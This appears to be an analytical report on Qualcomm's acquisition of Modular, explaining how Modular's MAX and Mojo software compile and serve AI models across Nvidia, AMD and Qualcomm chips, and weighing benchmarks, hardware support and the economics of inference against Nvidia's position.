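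Amon made a similar argument at the investor day, when Louis Miscioscia, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, compared Nvidia's position to Windows's and asked what stood in Modular's way. Amon replied that if Nvidia were the only option for inference, nobody else would be shipping chips. He thought Nvidia's hold was weaker in inference than in training, citing Google's TPUs and Nvidia's "acquisition" of Groq, a start-up that designs inference chips.

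Neither example supports his argument much. Google also trains its models on TPUs, so TPUs show that a hyperscaler can do without Nvidia for both training and inference. Nvidia took a non-exclusive license to Groq's technology, according to The Energy Mag, and now offers a Groq-based accelerator as part of its own platform. Customers who want a different design for inference can therefore get one from Nvidia.

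Marshall Choy of Rebellions, a Korean start-up that makes inference chips, told reporters that CUDA "is no longer a factor" in inference. Choy has a commercial interest in that claim, so customers' choices are better evidence. AlgeriaTech reports that Anthropic has agreed to use hundreds of thousands of TPUs, rising toward one million by 2027. It also says Amazon's Trainium2 gives 30 to 40 percent more performance for the money than the GPUs Amazon rents out, but it names no source for that figure, which matches Amazon's own marketing. Even with such savings on offer, Amazon had trouble winning over customers, and The Next Web notes that its internal documents once described CUDA as a major roadblock to the adoption of its chips.

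Open tools should help customers that can't afford to hire engineers to port their software. If a chipmaker connects its hardware to PyTorch and vLLM, a free program for serving AI models, developers can keep most of their code. In 2025, Modular's software on AMD's MI325 roughly matched vLLM on Nvidia's H200 for some popular open models, according to Latent Space. AMD's chip has more memory and bandwidth than the H200, so Modular's software may not have used it fully. But similar performance at a lower price would be enough reason for a customer to choose AMD's chip.

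Nvidia's results are the best argument that its inference customers are staying. Nvidia (2026) said in its annual review that inference had overtaken training as the dominant workload, and called the confidence that CUDA gives customers "one of the deepest moats we have created". If inference customers were leaving, that shift should have hurt Nvidia's results. Instead, data-center revenue in the October quarter was $107.6 billion, up 110 percent from a year earlier, and gross margin rose by 1.4 percentage points.

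These figures can't settle the question, because Nvidia doesn't report training and inference revenue separately (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Nvidia could also be losing market share while its revenue rises, if the whole market is growing fast enough. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent in the current quarter, but more expensive memory could explain that as easily as competition.

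Hyperscalers are still eager to buy from Nvidia even though several design their own accelerators. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that they put its newest platform, Vera Rubin, into production in about a month, half the time its predecessor took. He argues that Nvidia's protection has always come from the systems, software and supply chain around its chips rather than the chips themselves. Modular can help Qualcomm only with the software. Nvidia's supply commitments rose to $390 billion in the October quarter, and while memory and factory capacity are scarce, many customers will buy from whoever can deliver.

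Nvidia is also still adding to its software, and regular updates make the GPUs its customers already own faster. Old code can be a burden, though. Amon told investors that the incumbent platform was about 20 years old, and Lattner has compared it to Windows on a phone.

In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, for $12.93 billion, about four times what Modular was worth when Qualcomm completed its purchase. More than 18 million people use the site, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised in the announcement that developers wouldn't have to use Nvidia's chips, much as Qualcomm has promised to keep Modular's software open to other makers' hardware. Even if Nvidia keeps that promise, it would own the site where many developers choose their models, and could make sure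 that new models run well on its GPUs first.

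## How does Modular's software run one model on different chips?

Modular's software separates the description of a model, which is the same for every chip, from the code that depends on the chip. A developer can therefore move a model between supported chips without rewriting it. Engineers at Modular or the chipmaker still have to write code to support each new chip, and the model's speed depends largely on how well they write it.

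### From a model to a token

Suppose the owner of the egg-boiling chatbot moves it to MAX, Modular's software for running and serving models. Most of the preparation happens before anyone asks a question. The chatbot's developers choose a model that MAX already includes or describe their own in the programming language Python. MAX turns the model's description into a graph, which lists the model's operations and shows which earlier results each one uses. The graph doesn't have to specify a particular chip.

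MAX's compiler then simplifies the graph, mainly through fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel. Suppose three consecutive operations each change every number in a grid of 10 million two-byte numbers. If they run separately, each one reads 20 megabytes from memory and writes 20 megabytes back, for a total of 120 megabytes. A fused kernel reads each number once, makes all three changes inside the processor and writes the result once, for a total of 40 megabytes. Where memory is the bottleneck, that part of the model could run up to three times as fast. The compiler also sets the order of the operations and plans where to store their results, so that several results can use the same memory at different times.

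According to Spheron, which rents out GPUs, MAX can fuse operations that vLLM, a free serving program, would run as separate kernels. On Nvidia's H100, the benefit is clearest on a busy server and smaller with only one to five requests at a time.

After fusion, each operation in the graph needs a kernel for the chip in use. Modular's engineers write the most demanding kernels by hand in Mojo, the company's programming language. These include matrix multiplication and attention, the operation that calculates how much each earlier token matters for the next one. MAX's compiler generates many of the simpler kernels. The Mojo compiler then translates all of them into the chip's instructions.

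When a user asks about the egg, MAX's server groups the question with other requests and runs the compiled graph repeatedly. Each run adds a token to each answer in the group. When one answer ends, another request can take its place.

The server also has to manage memory. Reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token would be very slow, so the server stores some intermediate results for each earlier token in a KV cache. In a typical model with 8 billion parameters, these results take up about 130 kilobytes per token. A hundred conversations of 1,000 tokens each therefore fill about 13 gigabytes, which is more than the model itself takes up at one byte per parameter. Reserving enough space for the longest possible conversation would waste most of it, so MAX assigns the cache in small blocks as each conversation grows. vLLM introduced this method, and most serving software now uses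 it.

### What Modular Cloud adds

MAX can divide a large model among several chips, but a popular chatbot needs many copies of the model on many machines. Modular Cloud spreads users' requests across those machines and adds copies when traffic rises. It does this with a layer called Mammoth, which can also combine capacity from several cloud companies.

Modular's serving software can divide the work on a single request. In the first stage, prefill, the model processes all the question's tokens at once, and the chip's arithmetic usually limits the speed. In the second stage, decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, and memory usually limits the speed. An operator can give each stage its own group of chips and send the KV cache from one group to the other. For a 1,000-token question, the cache in the example above is 130 megabytes, which a 400-gigabit network link could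 carry in about 3 milliseconds.

This is the disaggregated inference that Qualcomm expects data centers to adopt. Modular's release notes describe a prefill group in which four chips share one model and a decode group that divides the model differently. That entry doesn't cover using one maker's chips for prefill and another's for decode, which is harder because both have to store the cache in a compatible form.

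Modular opened Modular Cloud to the public on 18 August 2026, the day of its ModCon conference. Customers can pay per token for a shared copy of a model or reserve their own machines. By June the service already offered large open models including GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.7, according to Modular (2026). Its best-known customer is MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that uses it to serve a model called M3. Modular's *ModCon 2026* (2026) puts MiniMax's traffic at billions of tokens per minute. Modular Cloud can handle heavy commercial use, but as of August its production work ran only on Nvidia and AMD GPUs.

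### Translation in stages

Much of the compiler's work is the same for every chip. Modular's tools reuse that work across chips with MLIR (Multi-Level Intermediate Representation), a compiler framework that Lattner helped create at Google. Google released MLIR as free software in 2019, and it is now part of the LLVM project.

An intermediate representation is a form of a program between the code people write and the instructions a chip executes. With three languages and four chips, engineers would need 12 translators to connect every language directly to every chip. If all the languages translate into one shared intermediate representation, engineers need only seven translators, three into it and four out of it.

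Lattner's earlier compiler toolkit, LLVM, also worked this way, but its shared form is close to machine instructions. In that form, a matrix multiplication is a long series of steps that load, multiply and add numbers. A compiler can't easily recognize those steps as a matrix multiplication, so it may fail to fuse it with the next operation or use the chip's special matrix circuits.

MLIR lets engineers keep several forms in one compiler and translate between them gradually. A matrix multiplication might pass through these stages:

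1. one operation that multiplies matrix A by matrix B
2. loops that work through the matrices in small blocks
3. operations on short rows of numbers or on the chip's matrix circuits
4. instructions for one particular chip

Chips can share most of the work in the early stages, but the last stages differ. Modular uses compilers for the first and last stages. Its engineers write the second stage by hand in Mojo for the hardest operations, because people who know a chip well can still divide up the work better than a general compiler can.

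For the final translation, Modular can also reuse LLVM's translators, which other people had already written for Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs and for Hexagon, the processor design behind Qualcomm's NPUs. *Modular and Qualcomm* (Reyes, Handa and colleagues, 2026) describes using the Hexagon translator to run Mojo on the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, a card with four of Qualcomm's inference chips.

Anyone can use MLIR, and OpenXLA and OpenAI's Triton language both do, so MLIR alone doesn't give Modular an advantage over its rivals. But Mojo is the first programming language built entirely on MLIR, according to *Mojo* (Godoy, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2025), a study of the language's speed by researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Tennessee.

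### Choices fixed in advance

Mojo looks much like Python, but it compiles to fast machine code, as C++ does. A programmer can leave some choices in a kernel open, such as the number format, block size and memory layout, and set them for each chip when compiling.

Fixing a setting early helps the compiler produce faster code. If a loop will always run eight times, the compiler can write out the eight steps one after another, so the chip doesn't have to check after each step whether to stop. The compiler can also leave out code meant for other chips. One piece of source code can therefore produce a specialized kernel for each chip, with no time lost selecting between versions when the kernel runs.

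The drawback, as Godoy and colleagues point out, is that the size of the data in some programs isn't known until the program runs. Chatbots have a mild form of this problem because questions vary in length. A kernel can handle it by fixing the size of each block and letting the number of blocks vary.

Engineers can also use Mojo to avoid changing the compiler. Qualcomm's driver expects a kernel's inputs as one list of memory addresses, but Mojo kernels normally take each input separately, with its own type. Converting between the two would usually require a new compiler stage. Reyes and colleagues report that their team instead wrote the conversion in Mojo, to run during compilation, and that this also made compiling faster.

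### One matrix multiplication on two GPUs

To multiply matrix A by matrix B, a chip computes each number in the result, C, from one row of A and one column of B. It multiplies the first number in the row by the first in the column, the second by the second and so on, then adds up the products. If both matrices have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, each number in C depends on 8,192 numbers. C has about 16.8 million numbers, so a simple kernel that fetched the row and column again for each one would read about 137 billion numbers from memory.

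A tiled kernel reads far fewer numbers because it computes C in square blocks called tiles. For a 128-by-128 tile, the chip reads 128 rows of A and 128 columns of B, about 1 million numbers, and can use each one 128 times. C contains 1,024 such tiles, so the total read falls to about 1.07 billion, or 128 times fewer.

The rows and columns for one tile are still too large for the small, fast memory beside the GPU's arithmetic units. The kernel therefore copies in a short piece of them at a time, multiplies the pieces and adds the products to running sums. The following sketch shows the structure. It is simplified, with invented function names, and wouldn't run as written:

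```
 1  def matmul[NUMBER_TYPE, TILE, STEP, BUFFERS](A, B, C):
 2      sums = zeros(TILE, TILE)
 3      for k in range(0, A.width, STEP):
 4          a = copy_piece[BUFFERS](A, k)
 5          b = copy_piece[BUFFERS](B, k)
 6          multiply_add(sums, a, b)
 7      save(C, sums)

 8  def multiply_add(sums, a, b):
 9      comptime if is_nvidia_gpu():
10          nvidia_matrix_instruction(sums, a, b)
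11      elif is_amd_gpu():
12          amd_matrix_instruction(sums, a, b)
```

The GPU runs this kernel once for each tile of C, working on many tiles at once. Lines 1 to 7 are the same for both makers' chips. In lines 9 to 12, the compiler keeps only the instruction for the chip it is compiling for. The copying function in lines 4 and 5 contains a similar choice.

The values in square brackets can also change. BUFFERS is the number of pieces the kernel keeps in fast memory at once, so that the GPU can copy in the next pieces while it multiplies the current ones. If STEP is 64, each buffer holds 128 by 64 numbers from A and 64 by 128 from B. At two bytes per number, that comes to 32 kilobytes. Reasonable settings for two GPUs might be:

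| | Nvidia H100 | AMD MI300X |
|---|---|---|
| Lines 1 to 7 | Same | Same |
| TILE and STEP | 128 and 64 | 128 and 64 |
| Fast memory for each group of arithmetic units | 228 KB | 64 KB |
| BUFFERS | 4, using 128 KB | 2, using 64 KB |
| Copying | Special copying unit | Ordinary load instructions |
| Matrix instruction | WGMMA, shared by 128 threads | MFMA, shared by 64 threads |

The kernel wouldn't fit on the AMD chip with Nvidia's four buffers. It would work on the Nvidia chip with AMD's two, but the arithmetic units might sit idle while data loads. Engineers usually have to try many combinations to find the fastest.

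Real kernels differ more from chip to chip than this sketch shows, even among one maker's chips. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, keeps the running sums in a new kind of memory, so a fast kernel needs a different structure. AMD's Radeon graphics chips have different matrix instructions from its data-center GPUs. Larson, a Modular engineer, called the company's first matrix multiplication kernels for Radeon "naive" and said improved versions were much faster.

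Qualcomm's chip differs even more, because it doesn't organize work into the large groups of threads that GPUs use. Its matrix unit also accepts numbers only in a special arrangement. When the model generates a token for one user, one of the matrices has only a single row, so rearranging the numbers takes more time than the matrix unit saves. The engineers wrote a separate kernel for that case, which uses the chip's general vector unit.

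### Who still has to rewrite code

Qualcomm claims that developers using Modular's platform don't need to rewrite their software for each type of chip. This is broadly true if MAX fully supports both the developer's model and chip. The developer can then select another chip and keep the same model and server.

Getting a model into MAX can take a lot of work. For MiniMax's M3, engineers had to build the model in MAX and write special kernels for its unusual form of attention. A company that has written its own CUDA kernels has to replace them too. Even then, a model may depend on a kernel that nobody has written for the new chip. On Apple's chips, such a model fails during compilation, according to *Packages*, Modular's documentation page on installation and supported hardware, so the chatbot's owner would find out before any users did.

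For a new type of chip, somebody has to do much more. Reyes and colleagues describe what their team reused and what it had to add for the Cloud AI 100 Ultra:

| Part of the software | Reused | Added or adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Existing model descriptions | A version of GPT-2 with more fused operations |
| Compilers | MAX's graph compiler, Mojo, LLVM's Hexagon translator | Access to the chip's matrix and copying units |
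| Kernels | Patterns for simple operations | Matrix multiplication, attention and other demanding operations |
| Control of the chip | MAX's general interface for devices | Connection to Qualcomm's driver |
| Communication between chips | Qualcomm's own library | Connection to MAX |
| Server | MAX's server and testing tools | Nothing |

According to the article, specialists at Modular and Qualcomm did the work of adapting software to this chip, and even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, got a special version. The article's opening claim that developers have to rewrite "none" of their software for a new accelerator leaves out this work. The approach is still useful because the specialists have to do most of the work only once for all customers.

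It is less clear how long this took, because Reyes and colleagues give two figures in the same article. They say that getting Gemma 4, a modern open model from Google, from its first kernels to a live service took "under six months", but also that the team went from a working Mojo compiler to serving Gemma 4 in less than three months. Both can be true, because engineers began writing Gemma 4 kernels while others were still working on GPT-2, but the shorter figure excludes some of the work.

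Outside companies can add chips too. HTEC, an engineering services company, connected Google's TPUs to Modular's platform in "only a few months with only a few engineers", according to Modular, whose staff played a supporting role. Modular also says that adding TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Qualcomm's chips took less than a tenth of the usual engineering effort. It doesn't explain how it measured the effort, so the HTEC example is better evidence.

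### Which chips it supports

Support ranges from GPUs that Modular tests for commercial use to chips that have run only one small model. By late 2026, it had reached this stage:

| Maker | Chips | State of support |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | B200 | Tested for serving models |
| Nvidia | B300, H200, H100, A100, L4, recent GeForce RTX cards, Jetson Orin and Thor, and others | Known to work for development |
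| AMD | MI300X, MI325X, MI355X | Tested for serving models |
| AMD | MI250X and many Radeon GPUs | Known to work for development |
| Apple | GPUs in M1 to M5 chips | Some models work |
| Intel, AMD, Apple and Arm-based designs | Most recent ordinary processors | Supported |
| Google and Amazon | TPU and Trainium | Added in August, production use to follow |
| Qualcomm | Cloud AI 100 Ultra | Runs Gemma 4, production use to follow |
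| Qualcomm | AI200 | Runs GPT-2 |
| Qualcomm | Snapdragon chips for phones and PCs | Work has begun |

The Nvidia, AMD and Apple entries come from the list Modular published with version 26.5 in August 2026. Only four GPUs on that list are labeled "tested for serving". Nvidia's H100, one of the most widely used AI accelerators, doesn't have the label, though it may well run many models without trouble. The software also runs on ordinary Intel-compatible processors from about 2013 onward, according to Modular's *System requirements*.

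Modular's software supports Qualcomm's accelerators, but only in an early form. Reyes and colleagues call the Cloud AI 100 Ultra the first NPU that the software supports, and say it was already serving tokens in Modular Cloud in August. The conference announcement from the same day puts its production use in "the coming months", so the August service was probably a trial. On the AI200, the first accelerator in Qualcomm's new Dragonfly line, the team had a working Mojo compiler and could run GPT-2.

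In October, Modular published the source code that lets MAX run on Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips and on ordinary processors. It planned to release the code for Qualcomm's Dragonfly chips and Google's TPUs in the following months. Until Modular releases the Qualcomm code, outside developers can't inspect or improve it.

Support for the NPUs in Qualcomm's phone and PC chips is further behind. At Qualcomm's Snapdragon Summit on 23 September, Lattner said Modular's software now covered chips from six major hardware companies. He also said work had begun on bringing it to Snapdragon, according to the Korean news article *퀄컴, 모듈러로 AI SW 통합…스냅드래곤까지 확대* (안, 2026). The egg-boiling chatbot's developers couldn't yet use MAX to run the same model on a Snapdragon phone and in a data center.

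### How fast it is

Tim Davis, Modular's co-founder and president, made the company's broadest speed claim in June 2026, when he told investors that its software was "up to 50% faster" at inference on other companies' hardware. If a customer's accelerators reached that best case and generated tokens 50 percent faster, the customer would need a third fewer accelerators. Davis said Modular had the numbers to prove it, but the Qualcomm transcript does not identify the model, chip or rival software behind the claim.

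Modular's published benchmarks are more specific. The comparisons below are its own:

| Date | Task | Chip | Compared with | Result for Modular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Serving language models | AMD MI355X | vLLM on Nvidia Blackwell | Faster in some tests |
| May 2026 | Matrix multiplication kernel for the Kimi K2.5 model | Nvidia B200 | FlashInfer, a library of fast kernels | Faster at every size tested |
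| May 2026 | Generating images with FLUX.1 | None given in the headline | PyTorch Diffusers | Up to 3.3 times faster |

The MI355X result, which Modular published with version 25.6 of its software, is the most relevant to switching chips. According to *MAX v25.6*, Modular's engineers got MAX running on that GPU within weeks. But the comparison changes both the chip and the software, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from MAX.

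The Kimi result, from Modular's *What's new*, better isolates the software's effect because both kernels ran on the same GPU. It covers only one operation, though. If that operation took 40 percent of the model's running time and became 20 percent faster, the whole model would be only about 7 percent faster. According to the release notes, the kernel "now" outperforms FlashInfer, which suggests an earlier version didn't.

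The FLUX.1 figure, from slides Modular presented in May 2026, looks the most impressive but has the weakest baseline. Diffusers is popular because it is easy to use and supports many models, but its standard settings aren't tuned for the highest speed. For a newer model, FLUX.2, Modular used a tougher baseline, Diffusers with PyTorch's compiler switched on.

Customers' results are less detailed. According to the same slides, Modular cut the average response time by 22 percent at Hippocratic, a health-care AI company, which let Hippocratic serve more patients on each machine. Modular also advertises a text-to-speech project that halved costs. Both improvements are probably real, but suppliers are unlikely to advertise customers who gained little, so these two results can't be taken as typical.

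OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to competing AI services, carried Modular Cloud for several months under the name ModelRun. Modular says the service ranked at or near the top for speed there, and that the testing company Artificial Analysis found much the same. These rankings are useful to someone choosing a service, but they are weaker evidence about the software, because a service can also be fast if it has newer GPUs or fewer users on each one.

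The Oak Ridge study is the most informative independent test of Mojo. Godoy and colleagues wrote four scientific programs in Mojo and ran the same code on an Nvidia H100 and an AMD MI300A. They compared it with versions in each maker's own language, CUDA for Nvidia and HIP for AMD, and ran each test at least 100 times. The table gives Mojo's speed as a percentage of the maker's version:

| Program | Nvidia H100 | AMD MI300A |
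|---|---|---|
| Updating a 3D grid from neighboring points | 82 to 87% | 100% |
| Copying, scaling and adding long lists | 101 to 102% | 100% |
| Multiplying two lists and adding up the products | 78% | 100% |
| Simulating how a drug molecule binds to a protein | 59 to 82% | 38% |
| Quantum chemistry, up to 256 atoms | 233 to 252% | Less than 1% |
| Quantum chemistry, 1,024 atoms | Less than 2% | No result |

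Mojo did well where memory speed was the limit, as in the first three rows. On the H100, its grid program used more of the processor's registers than CUDA's did, which the researchers think explains the gap. They attribute Mojo's slower drug simulation mainly to its lack of "fast math", a compiler option that speeds up calculations by allowing slightly less exact rounding. That can't be the whole explanation on AMD's chip, because Mojo was slower than HIP there even when HIP ran without fast math.

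The most extreme results came from the chemistry program, in which many threads have to add to the same numbers without overwriting each other's work. With 256 atoms, Mojo was two and a half times as fast as CUDA on the H100, but on the AMD chip it took 25 seconds while HIP took 0.18. With 1,024 atoms, Mojo took 147 seconds on the H100, while CUDA took less than 3. The same source code ran on both makers' chips, but it could be more than a hundred times slower on one than on the other.

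These results are a rough guide to the speed of AI models. Generating tokens usually depends on memory speed, which was Mojo's strength in the study, but none of the four programs multiplies large matrices or uses attention. When the study was done, Mojo had supported AMD's MI300 chips for only a few months. Its first stable version, 1.0, came out in August 2026, so some of the worst cases may have improved since.

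The only results for Qualcomm's own hardware come from the team that did the work. On the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, GPT-2 at first ran about 1.6 times slower in MAX than in an existing PyTorch version for the same chip. After roughly three weeks of tuning, it ran 6.7 times as fast as the PyTorch version, or nearly eleven times its initial speed in MAX. Much of the gain came from fusing operations and reducing delays in the driver. Those delays matter most in a small model like GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and finishes each operation quickly.

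Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, is a better test because it needs all four chips on the card. The chips have to exchange results in every layer, and the server's CPU has to direct each exchange. Reyes and colleagues say the model's speed in MAX is "on par" with its speed in the card's existing software. They don't give tokens per second for either model, so their results don't show how the card's speed compares with a GPU's.

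## What does Modular add to Qualcomm's data-center chips?

Modular adds software that also runs on other makers' chips, and a team experienced in tuning models for new hardware. Qualcomm could have kept selling its accelerators without Modular, because it already had software that could run many models on them. The products that need Modular most will probably bring in little revenue before fiscal 2028.

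### The software Qualcomm already had

To run a model on the Cloud AI 100, a developer usually starts with Efficient Transformers, a free library from Qualcomm. It takes an open model, replaces some parts with versions that suit the chip, and saves the result in ONNX, a standard file format for models. Qualcomm's compiler turns that file into a program for the chip, which the developer can then serve to users through vLLM. The developer has to set some limits before compiling, such as the longest conversation the program has to handle, and compile the model again to change them.

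When Qualcomm announced the AI200 and AI250 in October 2025, senior vice president Durga Malladi promised software with "one-click model deployment" and compatibility with the leading AI frameworks, according to HotHardware's *Qualcomm Launches AI250 & AI200 With Huge Memory Footprint*. In June 2026, Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen asked how mature the software was and pointed out that software had held back other companies entering the market.

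Amon's answer, in Qualcomm's transcript, was only partly about data centers. He named both "Triton" and ExecuTorch, PyTorch's software for running models on phones and other small devices. ExecuTorch doesn't help customers who run racks of AI200s.

Amon's claim that new models run on Qualcomm's accelerator within 24 hours is believable for models built much like earlier ones, because the library already covers most of their parts. A model with a new form of attention needs new kernels, which can take weeks. He didn't name any models or say how fast they ran.

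Modular's software took much longer to reach that point on the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, up to six months for Gemma 4, partly because engineers were building the foundations at the same time. Later additions took less time. Reyes and colleagues report that in the last three weeks of the project, the team added a second version of Gemma 4 and a technique for generating answers faster. Qualcomm's own tools may still be the quicker route for a familiar type of model.

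Modular also did not make the card much faster at running a large model, since Gemma 4 runs about as fast in Qualcomm's existing software as in MAX. The older software's main weakness was that few people outside Qualcomm used it. The Next Web (2026) wrote that Modular could provide a "developer on-ramp" that Qualcomm lacked. In *Qualcomm's Investor Day 2026*, Futurum analysts Blanchard and Burke (2026) called software one of the most glaring gaps in Qualcomm's AI plans compared with Nvidia. Futurum also does paid work for technology companies.

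Qualcomm's tools also worked only with its own chips. A cloud company that used Nvidia's GPUs had to learn and maintain a separate set of software to add Qualcomm's accelerators. Amon told investors that some cloud customers were already dealing with three to five software stacks.

Some lower layers of Qualcomm's software were still immature. Reyes and colleagues describe its interface for launching individual kernels as "relatively new" and its library for communication between chips as "relatively recent". They also had to write the card's first attention kernel to support a KV cache stored in small blocks, a standard feature of serving software on GPUs. Modular's software runs on top of Qualcomm's driver and communication library, so Qualcomm still has to improve those itself.

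### One request on two kinds of chip

Qualcomm's plans for disaggregated inference give it a more specific reason to want Modular. Pialis told investors that Qualcomm was designing some accelerators for prefill, when a model processes the prompt, and others for decode, when it generates the answer.

Suppose someone pastes a 10,000-token contract into a chatbot and asks for a 500-token summary. The model has 8 billion parameters, which take up 8 gigabytes. During prefill, the chip processes all 10,000 tokens together, which takes about 160 trillion operations. It needs to read the parameters from memory only about once, because it can apply each one to many tokens. Prefill also produces a KV cache of about 1.3 gigabytes.

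During decode, each new token takes only 16 billion operations, but the chip must reread all the parameters and the whole cache, about 9.3 gigabytes in total. Arithmetic therefore limits the speed of prefill, and memory bandwidth limits the speed of decode.

The table compares two hypothetical accelerators. The "arithmetic chip" performs 800 trillion operations a second and reads 2,000 gigabytes a second from memory. The "memory chip" performs 200 trillion operations and reads 8,000 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit network link connects them.

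| Where the request runs | Prefill | Moving the cache | Decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic chip only | 0.20 s | None | 2.33 s | 2.5 s |
| Memory chip only | 0.80 s | None | 0.58 s | 1.4 s |
| Prefill on the arithmetic chip, decode on the memory chip | 0.20 s | 0.03 s | 0.58 s | 0.8 s |

Splitting the request gives the user an answer sooner. It also takes 0.78 seconds of chip time instead of 1.38 on the memory chip alone, so the same number of chips could serve more people. The gain would be different in a real data center because chips process many users' requests at once. Splitting also helps there because a long contract can hold up other users' answers when one chip does both jobs.

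### What the software has to work out

Serving software has to decide whether to split each request between the arithmetic chip and the memory chip. For a 100-token question, using the arithmetic chip for prefill would save only about 4 milliseconds. The extra coordination could easily take longer than that, so the memory chip might as well handle the whole request.

The operator also needs the right number of chips in each group. In the contract example, decode takes nearly three times as long as prefill, so the operator needs about three memory chips for every arithmetic chip. If users start asking for 100-token summaries, decode takes only 0.12 seconds, and the operator needs five arithmetic chips for every three memory chips. If all the chips were identical, the software could move some from decode to prefill, but the memory chips are four times slower at prefill than the arithmetic chips.

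AI agents often send the same long text again at each step, with a little more added at the end. A chip that still has the KV cache from the previous step needs to process only the new tokens. If that chip is busy, the software has to compare the wait with the time needed to repeat the prefill on another chip. In this example, repeating the prefill takes 0.2 seconds, so the software should use another chip rather than wait half a second for the busy one.

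Chips from different makers may also store the cache differently. On the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, Reyes and colleagues store the cache as 8-bit whole numbers, which makes it about half as large. A GPU doing prefill might produce 16-bit numbers, arranged in another order and divided among a different number of chips. Software then has to convert the cache before decode can start. Engineers also have to test each pairing of prefill and decode chips, because small differences in rounding can change the answer. Three kinds of each would make nine pairings.

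Modular should have an advantage here because it writes the kernels and the server for every chip it supports, so it can make the cache formats match. An operator using each chipmaker's own software would have to match the formats itself. ABI Research, a market research firm, also expects Modular's software to help coordinate inference across different chips in Qualcomm's data-center systems.

Modular hasn't yet shown that it can divide one request between different kinds of accelerator, including Qualcomm's. At its August conference, Modular announced that the same model could run on several kinds of accelerator, which is easier. Nvidia is ahead in one respect, since its Dynamo software already separates prefill from decode and it sells both GPUs and a Groq-based accelerator. A customer that buys everything from Nvidia doesn't need to make different companies' chips work together.

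Communication between Qualcomm's own chips is another obstacle. On the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, the server's CPU has to direct every exchange, which adds delay. The second version of Gemma 4 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts, called experts, only a few of which work on each token. It uses only 3.8 billion of its 26 billion parameters at a time. Engineers often put different experts on different chips, but Reyes and colleagues didn't because sending tokens between the chips might have been too slow. They plan to offer that option once Qualcomm's library lets the chips communicate without the CPU.

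### Day-zero performance

Qualcomm plans to release a new accelerator every year, so it can't spend months tuning software after each launch. Suppose a new chip starts at 60 percent of its eventual speed, and engineers take six months to close the gap at a steady pace. Its successor would then be only six months away, and the customer would lose a tenth of the chip's potential output in its first year. For 1,000 chips at $3 an hour each, that is about $2.6 million of wasted spending.

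New models create the same problem more often. ABI Research says companies that sell inference compete intensely on how well they run a new open model within a day of its release. Once the AI200, AI250 and AI300 are all in use, Qualcomm will need fast kernels for each popular model on three generations of chip.

Engineers can test their kernels on a simulator before a chip exists. The simulator is slow but shows whether the results are correct. They adjust the kernels when the first chips arrive from the factory. Modular's shared compiler and server should leave them less code to write for each chip generation. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, made the same point after the August conference, provided that Modular carries out its plan.

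Modular joined Qualcomm too late to have much influence on the AI250's memory. On 29 July, the day Qualcomm announced it had completed the purchase, Amon told analysts that Qualcomm had taped out its first HBC design, according to LSEG's *Q3 2026 Qualcomm Inc Earnings Call* (2026). A chip designer tapes out a chip by sending the finished design to the factory. The two companies were already working together by then, so Modular's engineers may have given some advice. But the AI300 is probably the first accelerator they can help shape from inside Qualcomm.

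They still have a lot to do before the AI250 is ready for customers:

| Part of the software | Progress by August 2026 | Work needed for the AI250 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Works on the Cloud AI 100 Ultra and AI200 | Support for HBC |
| Kernels | Gemma 4 on the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, only GPT-2 on the AI200 | Fast kernels for the models customers actually use |
| Communication | Four chips on one card, directed by the CPU | Fast exchanges among all the cards in a rack |
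| Serving | Early service on the Cloud AI 100 Ultra | Reliable service under heavy use, with prefill and decode on separate chips |

The kernels may need more than small adjustments for the AI250. When serving a single user, the Cloud AI 100 Ultra runs decode on its vector unit instead of its matrix unit, which works while memory is the bottleneck. The AI250's memory should be much faster, so data may arrive more quickly than a vector unit can process it. Engineers would then have to redesign the kernel.

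Qualcomm expects to send customers samples of the AI250 in mid-2027, about a year after it bought Modular. Experience with Gemma 4 suggests a year is enough to get several large models running. Making them fast across a whole rack is harder, and Modular's published work on Qualcomm's hardware so far covers only one card.

Qualcomm may need Modular's software in time to demonstrate its HBC chips, before customers commit to them. Amon said in July that many potential customers wanted to see working chips before deciding, and that Qualcomm would show them in the coming quarters. Customers can judge a chip only by how it runs with the software available, so poor kernels could make good hardware look slow. If Modular's software isn't ready, Qualcomm can use its existing tools. Amon told investors that the company would keep supporting the standard tools while it developed something better.

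At the investor day, Qualcomm also announced a partnership with Hugging Face, under which an AI agent would set up and tune new models for Qualcomm's chips with "zero manual integration work". Less than three months later, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. The partnership may survive, but Qualcomm now has more reason to want its own software team.

### Does performance per watt set the cost?

When it announced the purchase, Qualcomm argued that performance per watt drives the cost of inference. Arithmetic shows that this is true in some data centers but not in most.

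A chip's efficiency can be expressed as *T*, the number of tokens it generates per joule of energy. This is the same as tokens per second per watt. A million tokens take 1,000,000 / *T* joules, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. If electricity costs *p* dollars per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million tokens costs

*p* / (3.6 × *T*) dollars.

At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and one token per joule, the electricity to generate a million tokens costs 2.2 cents. If the chip costs $3 an hour, not counting electricity, and generates 1,000 tokens a second, it produces 3.6 million tokens an hour at 83.3 cents per million. These prices are illustrative, but electricity would have to be many times more expensive to become the larger cost.

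| Change | Chip, per million tokens | Electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 cents | 2.2 cents | 85.6 cents |
| Same speed on half the power | 83.3 cents | 1.1 cents | 84.4 cents |
| 50 percent faster on the same power | 55.6 cents | 1.5 cents | 57.0 cents |

Halving the power saves the operator about 1 percent. Making the chip 50 percent faster saves a third, mostly because the chip produces more tokens per hour. Both changes improve performance per watt, but the chip's price and speed affect the operator's costs much more than its electricity use does.

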